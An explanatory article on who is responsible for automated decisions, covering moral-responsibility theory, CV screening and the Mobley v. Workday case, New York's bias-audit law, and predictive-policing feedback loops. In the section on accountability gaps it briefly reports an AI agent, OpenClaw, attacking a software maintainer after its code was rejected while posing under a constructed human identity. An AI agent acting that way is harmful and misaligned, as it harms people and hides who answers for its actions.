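# Responsibility for automated decisions: who answers when no person visibly decided

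## What is an automated decision, and what does it mean to be responsible for one?

An automated decision is an outcome for a person that software produces or largely determines, whether or not a human signs it off. Employers use such software to screen job applicants, police forces to choose where to patrol, carmakers to steer vehicles, and governments to grant or stop benefits. When a decision is wrong, the person affected usually wants to know who is responsible. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about why that is hard to answer. It is hard partly because many people in an organisation each contribute a little, and partly because "responsible" has several meanings that can apply to different people.

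Derek Mobley, an American job seeker, applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., according to his lawsuit as summarised by the law firm Fisher Phillips in *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit*. He sued Workday, which sells hiring software to employers, and alleged that he had been rejected for more than 100 jobs at the screening stage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases. In July 2024 a federal judge let much of the case go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The timing of the rejection email supported an inference that the decision was automated, as the law firm Cooley explains in *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

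A lawsuit at that stage establishes little about who chose what, so a hypothetical applicant is more useful for separating the questions. She is 58 and applies to a haulage firm for a job as a dispatcher. Some years earlier, a data supplier sold records of past hires, few of whom were over 55. A model builder used those records to train a scoring model, which came to score qualifications from the 1980s lower. A vendor put the model into a hiring platform and sold it to the haulage firm. A manager there, facing 900 applications, set the cut-off at 70 points out of 100. The applicant scores 64, and the platform sends her a rejection email. A recruiter is supposed to check a sample of rejections every week but has not opened one for months.

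Real hiring runs through much the same chain. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed the research and three sets of rules on hiring software, and concluded that no single party can see enough of the system to audit it. They add that a CV parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's threshold can each look unbiased alone but discriminate in combination. In the invented case, likewise, a score of 64 does the applicant no harm until someone sets a cut-off above it, and a cut-off of 70 would be unremarkable if the model treated older people evenly. Their paper is a review, so it explains how such failures arise but doesn't measure how often they do.

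The object to examine is the socio-technical system, meaning the software together with the people, organisations, rules and data through which it has its effects. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) lists software errors among the causes, alongside poor testing, bad interface design and weak follow-up of accident reports. Inspecting the code would not have revealed another problem, described in Computing Cases' *Therac-25*, a set of teaching materials: the camera in the treatment room was unplugged, so the operator could not see that the patient was in trouble.

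### How much the software settles

Some automated systems only advise. A hiring platform might show a recruiter a score, but the recruiter still reads the CV and writes the rejection. Other systems decide unless a person intervenes, such as a platform that sends rejections every Friday to everyone on a list except those the recruiter has removed. Others decide alone and send the rejection within the hour. An older version of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the engineering terms for the two ends of this range: an open-loop system recommends an action that a user may or may not take, while a closed-loop system makes a decision and acts on it without human oversight.

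One product can do several of these things at once. Mobley's complaint, as Cooley quotes it, describes software that recommended some candidates and rejected others. Software that formally only gives advice can also decide outcomes in practice. If a recruiter receives a ranked list of 900 people and reads only the first 50, the ranking has decided the outcome for the person in 600th place. The definition above therefore includes outcomes that software "largely settles".

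An applicant learns little from the common assurance that there is a "human in the loop". *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, points out that the phrase does not specify responsibility. It recommends that employers record, for every stage, who owns each requirement, who can change a score or filter, who approves an action such as a rejection, and how a candidate can contest the data.

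### Five meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of responsibility, and later writers have added others. Five senses matter here, and in the haulage firm's case they apply to different people.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind and does not imply fault. Everyone in the chain, from the data supplier to the recruiter, has it because each did or omitted something that helped cause the rejection.

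Role responsibility means the duties someone has in advance because of their position. The recruiter had a duty to check a sample of rejections and neglected it. The manager who set the cut-off did not have that duty, but may have had a duty to ask how the scores behaved before relying on them.

How much blame people deserve depends on what they knew and could do. Suppose the vendor's head of product had seen test results showing the penalty on older qualifications and left those results out of the manual. That person probably deserves more blame than anyone else in the story, despite never having heard of the applicant or the haulage firm.

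Answerability means being open to a justified demand to explain and defend what happened. Suppose the firm's head of hiring started last month and neither caused the rejection nor neglected any duty. The applicant can still fairly ask the new head why the firm turned her down, and "I wasn't here" is not an adequate reply from someone who now speaks for the firm's hiring. Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero (2026), in *Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems*, call this expectation of reasons "accountability". Many political scientists, following Mark Bovens, use that word more narrowly for an institutional relationship in which an actor must explain itself to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee, that can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. The distinction is useful because a person may owe an explanation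 that no institution can compel.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. Here it would probably fall on the haulage firm as a company. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that American anti-discrimination law was designed for employers who control the whole hiring process, so it leaves them liable for tools they cannot inspect. Liability does not always require blame, since under strict liability a party must pay even if no one shows that it did something wrong.

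### When blame is fair

Most accounts of moral responsibility set at least two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over the outcome, which philosophers often take to mean that they could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom to act as a further condition and connects it with strong autonomy, which means governing oneself by one's own reasons. This differs from functional autonomy, which is a machine's ability to run unattended.

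In *Designing Responsibility*, a study of failures in large organisations, Thompson (2017) argues that ignorance excuses people only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake still should have known of the risk if mistakes of that kind were probable and a competent person in the job would have expected them. By this standard, the manager's excuse of not knowing that the model marked down older people looks fairly weak, since unfair scoring is by now a familiar risk of hiring software. The data supplier's excuse is stronger if it sold the records for an unrelated purpose.

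Thompson is similarly strict about the excuse "I had no choice". Officials who say this usually mean that they did not choose which options they had. The recruiter may not have had time to read every rejected CV, but could have read ten, or told the manager that the weekly check had lapsed. Having few options changes what we can blame someone for, and often how much, but it seldom removes blame altogether.

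### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the general difficulty "the problem of many hands". Because many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions. The hierarchical one holds whoever is at the top responsible, which in the haulage firm could mean a chief executive who has never heard of the platform. The collective one holds the whole group responsible, which makes the careless data supplier and the vendor who hid the test results equally responsible. Thompson preferred to ask whether each individual contributed causally, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

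In a large organisation nearly everyone is replaceable, so the recruiter can object that anyone else in the post would have skipped the checks too. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it works for every possible substitute, and then nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore adjusts the causal test so that an action counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome, had no other sufficient action been present. He also recommends describing outcomes narrowly, because someone may well be to blame for the buyer never seeing the test results, even though there is no culprit for a broad problem such as older people struggling to find work.

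Assigning blame to individuals accounts for more of the harm than people tend to expect, but Thompson concedes that the harm can still be larger than all the individual faults put together. For example, a few modest lapses at one vendor could affect older applicants at every firm that bought the platform. He proposes giving named people the job of monitoring and correcting an organisation's structure, so that someone is to blame when a known defect persists. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which he admits are hard to combine because the people who know an organisation best tend to depend on it. The proposal also addresses only future harm, so it offers nothing to the applicant who has already been rejected.

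### Four barriers to accountability in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing was eroding accountability, and identified four barriers to it. These barriers interfere with different parts of the process of assigning blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how each barrier applies to machine learning.

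When many people contribute to a system, it can be hard to tell who caused a harm. This is known as the problem of many hands. Software adds to the problem because companies spread decisions across teams, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can also fail. Machine learning makes it worse because developers often start from another company's general-purpose model, which many people have already helped build.

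Calling errors "bugs" hides fault by treating them as a natural hazard of programming, so that no one did anything wrong by producing one. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible with statistical models, which are expected to make some mistakes. They imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. When it misses one, the developers can truthfully say that it is performing as promised, but the error rate results from human choices, including the choice to put the system into use.

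Blaming the computer hides the people who ought to answer for the harm. People are tempted to do it because the computer now does a job that a responsible person used to do, and its action is often the last step before the harm. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which plays a causal role but intends nothing.

Software companies seek ownership without liability by claiming strong property rights in their products and using licence terms, which few customers read, to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. A vendor can also use those property rights to withhold evidence, for example by citing trade secrets to refuse an independent audit.

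Researchers disagree about how fixed these barriers are. Cooper and colleagues think they result from how people make and sell software, so people can weaken them. Their best evidence is that researchers in algorithmic fairness worked to reduce discriminatory outputs when they could have dismissed them as unavoidable error. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of actors, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard people try. They base this on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, which are reasonable evidence of the kinds of obstacles people describe but much weaker evidence of impossibility. They also accept that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes, so their view is closer to that of Cooper and colleagues than their title suggests.

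### Responsibility gaps and accountability gaps

Two different situations can leave a victim with no one to blame. In a responsibility gap, someone ought to be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions because each person either lacked the relevant control or could not reasonably have known. Some philosophers argue that autonomous systems create such gaps, partly because, as Goetze notes in *Mind the Gap*, designers are causally distant from what their systems eventually do. In an accountability gap, at least one person meets the conditions, but institutions fail to make that person explain, face sanctions or put things right.

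What Braham and van Hees call fragmented responsibility is an intermediate case that is easy to mistake for a responsibility gap. Several people are responsible, each for a different feature of the outcome. If the manager answers for the cut-off and the vendor's head of product answers for the missing test results, nobody answers for the whole rejection, but there are still two people to question.

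Accountability gaps can be deliberate. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe a distinct wrong in which someone hands an action to a technology and lets that prevent others from demanding an account of the results. Anonymity can have a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues examine an incident in which OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, attacked the maintainer of a software project after the code it had submitted was rejected. The agent operated under a constructed human identity, and its operator could not be identified. Someone presumably set the agent running and may or may not deserve blame for what followed, but no one can ask the operator for an account without knowing who that is.

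The distinction affects which remedies are worth trying. Better records, rights to an explanation and regulators with real powers can close an accountability gap. They do little about a responsibility gap, where even a perfect investigation would find no one at fault. In that case, the realistic choices are to compensate victims without proof of fault or not to let software make the decision.

The haulage firm's applicant cannot tell whether no one was at fault or whether someone was and has not had to say so. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (Rana, 2026), an analysis for the digital rights group Masaar, observes that rejected candidates often do not know whether anyone read their application, and that the evidence stays with the organisation that designed or bought the tool. Rana gives the example of iTutorGroup, which agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit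 alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Such an explicit rule is easy to trace once an investigator has access to the system. The haulage firm's applicant faces a learned scoring pattern and a cut-off that looks neutral, and she has no access to either.

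## How does CV screening reject people without anyone deciding to?

A hiring platform can reject an applicant without anyone opening her application, by applying settings that several people chose at different times, usually before she applied. The haulage firm's dispatcher vacancy is a convenient case for following one application and identifying, at each step, who made the choice that matters and who can see that choice.

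### From upload to rejection email

The platform first parses the CV into database fields such as job titles, dates and qualifications. Parsers make simple mistakes, such as skipping a job title inside a table. The vendor's engineers choose what happens to text that the parser cannot place. They could have the platform send the file to a person, but if they leave the field blank, later steps may treat the blank as a missing qualification. The applicant can catch the mistake only if the form shows her the fields. A recruiter could catch it by comparing the fields with the original CV, but has little reason to check someone the platform has already rejected.

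Knock-out questions come next, and one wrong answer to a question such as "Do you hold a current driving licence?" ends the application. The employer chooses these rules, and anyone with access to the settings can read them, though someone may have written a rule years ago for a different job. The applicant sees the question but often can't tell that it is decisive. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. About 88% agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified candidates for high-skilled jobs because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description. This was a survey of opinion, so it doesn't show how many people were rejected, but the executives were describing criteria that their own companies had set.

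The platform then scores or ranks whoever is left. One tool that does this is Workday's Candidate Skills Match. According to Workday's description, included in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the tool extracts skills from the job posting and the application, estimates how well they match, and reports the result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Employers can switch it on or off. With a tool like this, the vendor's engineers choose the training data and the boundaries between grades, which an employer may never see. Whoever writes the job posting also affects the scores, probably without realising it. A posting that asks for "route-planning software" could lower the grade of a dispatcher whose CV names only the product she used.

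The haulage firm's manager turned scores into rejections by typing 70 into a settings page, and anyone who audits the firm can find the number. Many employers set no number, and their recruiters read down a ranked list until they have enough people to interview. The cut-off is wherever the recruiter stopped, which depends on how many people applied and how busy the recruiter was that week, and it may not be recorded.

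The last step is the rejection message. The platform may send it as soon as an application's status changes, or a recruiter may select 800 names and click once. That click counts as a human sign-off, although the recruiter has considered none of the applicants individually. The employer also chooses when the email goes out, and a three-day delay would have hidden the speed that made Mobley's rejection look automated.

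### Measuring who passes

These choices concern categories of applicants, so a fault in them is easier to see in pass rates than in any one application. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rough test called the four-fifths guideline. An investigator divides one group's pass rate by the highest group's rate and generally treats a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The employer may then have to show that the job justifies the requirement.

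Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the haulage firm, and 90 men (45%) and 60 women (30%) pass the screen. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67, well under the guideline of 0.8. Twelve more women would have had to pass to meet it.

The overall ratio doesn't identify the step that caused the gap, and testing each step separately can miss the combined effect that Sharma and Molamohammadi describe. Say the knock-out questions let through 120 of the men and 98 of the women, a ratio of 0.82. The scoring step then passes 90 of those 120 men and 60 of those 98 women, again a ratio of 0.82. Each step satisfies the guideline, but the ratios multiply, so the ratio for the whole screen is 0.67. An employer that checked its questions and a vendor that checked its model could both truthfully report a pass.

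Another weakness of the guideline is that the ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. If nine of 20 men and six of 20 women pass, the ratio is the same 0.67, but chance could easily produce it. With 200 of each and the same pass rates, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 500 times. The ratio also depends on how selective the screen is. If 90% of men and 75% of women pass, the gap is still 15 percentage points and women fail two and a half times as often as men, but the ratio is 0.83 and the screen satisfies the guideline. A manager can therefore change the ratio by changing the cut-off, without anyone altering the model.

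### Bias in models and in recruiters

Employers now also use general-purpose language models to assess CVs. Researchers usually audit these models by giving them CVs that differ only in a name suggesting a particular race or sex. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had several widely used models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, and scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an otherwise similar candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

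Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps, partly in a different direction. When they added details a real employer would supply, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Instructions telling the model not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but stopped working once these details were added.

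The two audits had similar results for women but different results for Black men, probably because the bias depends on the model and on the wording around the CV. If so, an employer learns little about its own system from someone else's audit. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which makes the exact figures even less useful.

Human recruiters are also biased. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. A distinctively Black name made employers 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact the applicant. Neumark, Burn and Button (2019), in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, sent more than 40,000 applications and found that women in their mid-sixties got 47% fewer callbacks for administrative jobs than women of about 30.

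These experiments are better evidence of what happens to applicants than the audits of models, because they recorded how real employers behaved. They are less clear evidence of how recruiters decide, since a large company's software may have screened some of the applications before any recruiter saw them. The two language-model audits concentrated on race and sex, so they are little help with an age claim like Mobley's. Overall, the evidence doesn't show whether replacing recruiters with models makes hiring more or less biased on average. The two kinds of bias don't simply cancel out when a person reviews a model's output, because recruiters in experiments often follow biased advice.

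Kline and colleagues also found that companies varied widely in how much they discriminated. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. This variation gives applicants some protection, because they may do better at the next company. They could lose that protection if many companies used the same screen.

### When many employers share a screen

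If an applicant has a 10% chance of passing the screen at each of 100 employers, and the screens are independent, the chance that all 100 reject her is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. If all 100 employers use the same screening result, the chance is 90%. Among a million such applicants, about 27 would be rejected by all 100 employers in the first case and 900,000 in the second.

No employer could detect the difference from its own records. In both cases, each employer rejects 90% of these applicants, and the average applicant passes ten screens. With a shared verdict, though, the same 100,000 people get all the passes. An employer might satisfy every fairness test on its own figures while contributing to a pattern that only the vendor, or a regulator with data from many employers, could see.

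Real hiring falls between fully independent and fully shared decisions. If 50 of the employers shared a decision and the other 50 judged independently, the chance of rejection by all of them would be about 0.5%, roughly 170 times the chance if all 100 judged independently. Employers may also reject the same applicant for a legitimate reason, such as lacking a licence they all require. A long run of rejections is therefore a reason to investigate whether a shared screen is at fault, but only weak evidence that one is.

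Employers can also be worse off when they all screen with the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that they can make worse hires as a group, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each used before. Employers who make different mistakes can hire good candidates that others missed.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

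Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, filed in February 2023, is the best-known attempt to hold a vendor liable for a screening tool that many employers use. The court dismissed the first complaint but allowed an amended one, which alleged that Workday's tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The amended complaint claimed both intentional discrimination, which requires a purpose, and disparate impact, which requires only that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

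On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Mobley's amended complaint against Workday (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, and awareness of a discriminatory effect would not be enough. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. Lin thought it relevant that Mobley had been rejected for more than 100 jobs across many industries, with Workday the common factor, and compared this to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants like him.

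Workday had argued that anti-discrimination law did not cover it, because it was a software vendor and not an employer. But the relevant statutes also cover an employer's "agent", and Lin held that Workday could be one if its customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program did that job. Lin distinguished this from an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discarding everyone over 40. In that case, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that carries the rejections is the employer's agent. On this reasoning, the employer alone is probably responsible for a knock-out question it wrote, while the vendor may share responsibility for a score its model produced. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers.

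At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyers to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who have no idea it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor is not liable either, nobody is, and Lin wrote that agent liability exists to close that gap. This would be an accountability gap rather than a responsibility gap, because the vendor plainly deserves blame.

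On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. Lin applied a lenient standard, close to plausibility, and left a stricter review until both sides had gathered evidence. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, so the group had no members. Lin replied that passing a "low" score to an employer could count as a denial, even if the software could not reject anyone by itself, and left open whether a "fair" or "good" score could count too. The group excludes people whom employers screened using only their own criteria. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications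 through its software in that period, but Lin did not consider the group's possible size a reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

Later rulings mostly settled which claims could continue:

- In July 2025 Lin kept in the collective people screened by HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired in 2024, after the lawsuit began, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025).
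- In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, and not only existing employees, may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, as HR Dive notes. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal at once, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so a higher court could still reject the federal age claim on this ground.
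- On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe the order.
- On 22 June 2026 Lin confirmed a tentative ruling that the plaintiffs could also sue under California law, even those living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that Workday's liability under that law would rest on its own conduct, not its customers'. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and a theory based on Workday's own hiring.

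On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class as well, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Its central defence is that employers make the decisions. A spokesperson told HR Dive in June that customers keep full control of hiring and that the tools consider job qualifications, not protected traits.

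In its November filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday disputes the idea of a shared verdict. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If so, the screens may be much more independent of each other than Mobley's theory allows. Workday also says that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the case, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

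Workday also points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is fairly weak evidence. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, so most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A useful comparison would need the rates for older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. A more serious problem for the collective is the lack of proof that the AI scored particular people, although applicants could hardly supply that themselves. Workday told the court in 2025 that it could look up an individual's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consented.

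No court has decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone because of age, race, sex or disability. No court has found that Workday in fact acted as its customers' agent, or that software rejected Mobley. At a hearing on 9 March 2027, the court will consider whether the claims can proceed as a group, which would not settle those questions.

### New York City's audit law

Workday can keep its bias tests private because American federal law does not generally require vendors to publish them. New York City tried to make some of this information public with Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool on city residents must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and give candidates at least ten business days' notice (N'dure, *NYC Local Law 144*). Penalties start at $500 and rise to $1,500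 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

The audit must compare outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, but need not cover age. For tools that produce scores, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) object in *Local Law 144* that this can miss differences elsewhere in the range. For example, half the men and half the women might score above a median of 50, giving a ratio of 1. But if 25% of the men and only 5% of the women score above 70, an employer with a cut-off of 70 passes women at a fifth of the rate for men. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. An audit of the tool alone could miss a gap that builds up over several steps.

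Employers have considerable room to decide that the law does not apply to them. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), and an employer can conclude that its recruiters still exercise enough discretion to fall outside it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that researchers found only nineteen published audits in the first six months. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer that posts nothing may have no covered tool or may have decided that its tool isn't covered.

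In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible breaches at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

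Complaints could make up for weak inspections, but applicants often don't know that software screened them, as the Comptroller's office acknowledged in a newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Even with full enforcement of the law, the haulage firm's applicant, if she lived in New York, would learn only that the firm used a scoring tool and how its results differed by sex and race. She would not learn how they differed by age.

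## How does predictive policing turn old records into decisions about people?

Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Place-based software marks small areas on a map for patrol, and a decision about a person comes later, when an officer stops someone there. Person-based software scores named individuals, so it singles people out before any officer has met them. Both kinds depend on what victims reported and what officers found, and officers find more where they spend more time. The haulage firm's hiring model had a similar problem with its records of past hires, but officers add to police records every day, partly by acting on the forecasts.

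### How PredPol forecasts places

PredPol, an American company that changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, sold the best-known place-based system. Its model comes from earthquake science. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while, and burglaries show a similar pattern. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe a version that divides a police division into boxes 150 metres square and calculates a crime rate for each box:

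λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

- λ(t) is the expected rate of crime in the box at time t, for example in crimes per day.
- μ is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of records and treats as constant.
- t_i is the time of the i-th recorded crime in the box, and Σ adds up the contributions of all those recorded before t.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers.
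- ω sets how quickly the effect fades, and 1/ω is the average delay before a triggered crime.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A newly recorded burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which doubles the rate to 0.04. A week later the boost has fallen by half, to about 0.01, and after a month it is almost gone.

Nobody observes which crimes triggered which, so the software estimates this in rounds. It starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω, calculates how likely each crime is to have followed from an earlier one, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change. In the Los Angeles trial, the software did this at 4 a.m. each day and ranked the boxes. Officers received a printed map of the top 20 at roll call.

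The formula does not use race or income, but people made several choices that affect its output. Mohler and colleagues say they chose the one-year window subjectively, and they set the box size to match a city block in one Los Angeles division. Someone also has to decide which crimes to count. The most important limitation is that the software has no direct data on crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that PredPol in effect predicts where people will report or discover incidents.

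### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign and colleagues use a simple model, an urn of coloured balls, to show what can go wrong. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the only police officer goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

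Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 60 records and B with 30, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. The officer goes to A two days out of three. If the officer has a 30% chance of finding a crime on a visit to either district, the chance of a new record on any given day is 20% for A and 10% for B. After a year A has about 133 records and B about 67. A chief who checked the forecast against the new data would find a good fit, because A again had twice as many new records as B.

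More time does not correct this. A's share of patrols eventually settles at a value that depends on luck and on the starting records. An equal split would be right, but A's share averages two-thirds, and with 60 and 30 starting records it has about a 95% chance of settling between 57% and 76%. With only six and three, luck matters more, and B has about a one-in-seven chance of ending up with most of the patrols.

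So when crime is equal, the loop tends to preserve an old disparity rather than enlarge it. The "runaway" in the paper's title requires unequal crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, although its fair share would be about 52%. But if both districts began with 100 records, the urn would need trillions more before the second district got even 90% of the patrols. When one district has twice the crime of the other, it reaches that share after about 9,000 records.

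Their simulations are more realistic because old records gradually drop out, roughly as they do from PredPol's one-year window. They used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, to compare the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. Over 1,000 simulated days in the urn model, the share of police sent to the neighbourhood with more recorded incidents moved towards 100%, although its share of the estimated crime was 56.7%.

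The loop weakens when most records come from residents, because people can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. If A and B have equal crime and residents of both report it accurately, their reports eventually erase the difference in starting records. If crime is unequal, some distortion remains. For example, if B has twice as much crime as A, and reports and police discoveries count equally, B ends up with about 73% of the patrols, when 67% would be proportionate. Forecasts of burglary or car theft should therefore be safer than forecasts of drug crime, which police mostly find for themselves. But victims in some areas are less likely to call the police, and the software then sends fewer patrols there.

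Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If A gets 90% of the patrols and B gets 10%, the police discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. This offsets the extra crimes recorded in A because more officers patrol there. In simulations, the corrected forecasts moved close to the true crime rates, although the simulations assumed that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. A police force could do this without access to the vendor's code, because the correction changes only the records that go into the software. That makes it harder for a police chief to say that nothing could be done because the software's workings were secret.

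### Is the software worse than what it replaced?

Police concentrated on high-crime areas long before PredPol, usually by mapping recent incidents, and those maps have the same weakness. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using real crime records from Baltimore. It simulated 300 days of patrols under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. The crimes that simulated officers detected each day went into the next day's forecast.

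PredPol's method detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. In six of them it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, compared with six when patrols followed a map of the past month's crimes and three when they followed a map of the past year's. PredPol was fairer at first but became less fair more quickly, so the ranking might change over a longer period.

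The direction of the bias depended on the data. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when Semsar and colleagues gave PredPol only aggravated assaults, but in most settings they drifted towards White ones when the data included all recorded crimes. A city therefore can't assume that a result from Oakland, or a vendor's test in another city, applies to it. The simulation treated Baltimore's records as the full truth about crime, assumed that people everywhere report 40% of crimes, and ignored any deterrent effect of patrols. It is therefore better evidence about how the methods differ than about what would happen in Baltimore.

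### Tests in Los Angeles and Plainfield

The strongest evidence for PredPol's method is the trial that Mohler and colleagues ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Every day, an analyst and the software each marked boxes on a separate map. Officers were given one of the two maps at random and didn't know there were two kinds. In the division where the researchers could test accuracy without patrols affecting the results, the software's boxes contained 4.7% of the crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%.

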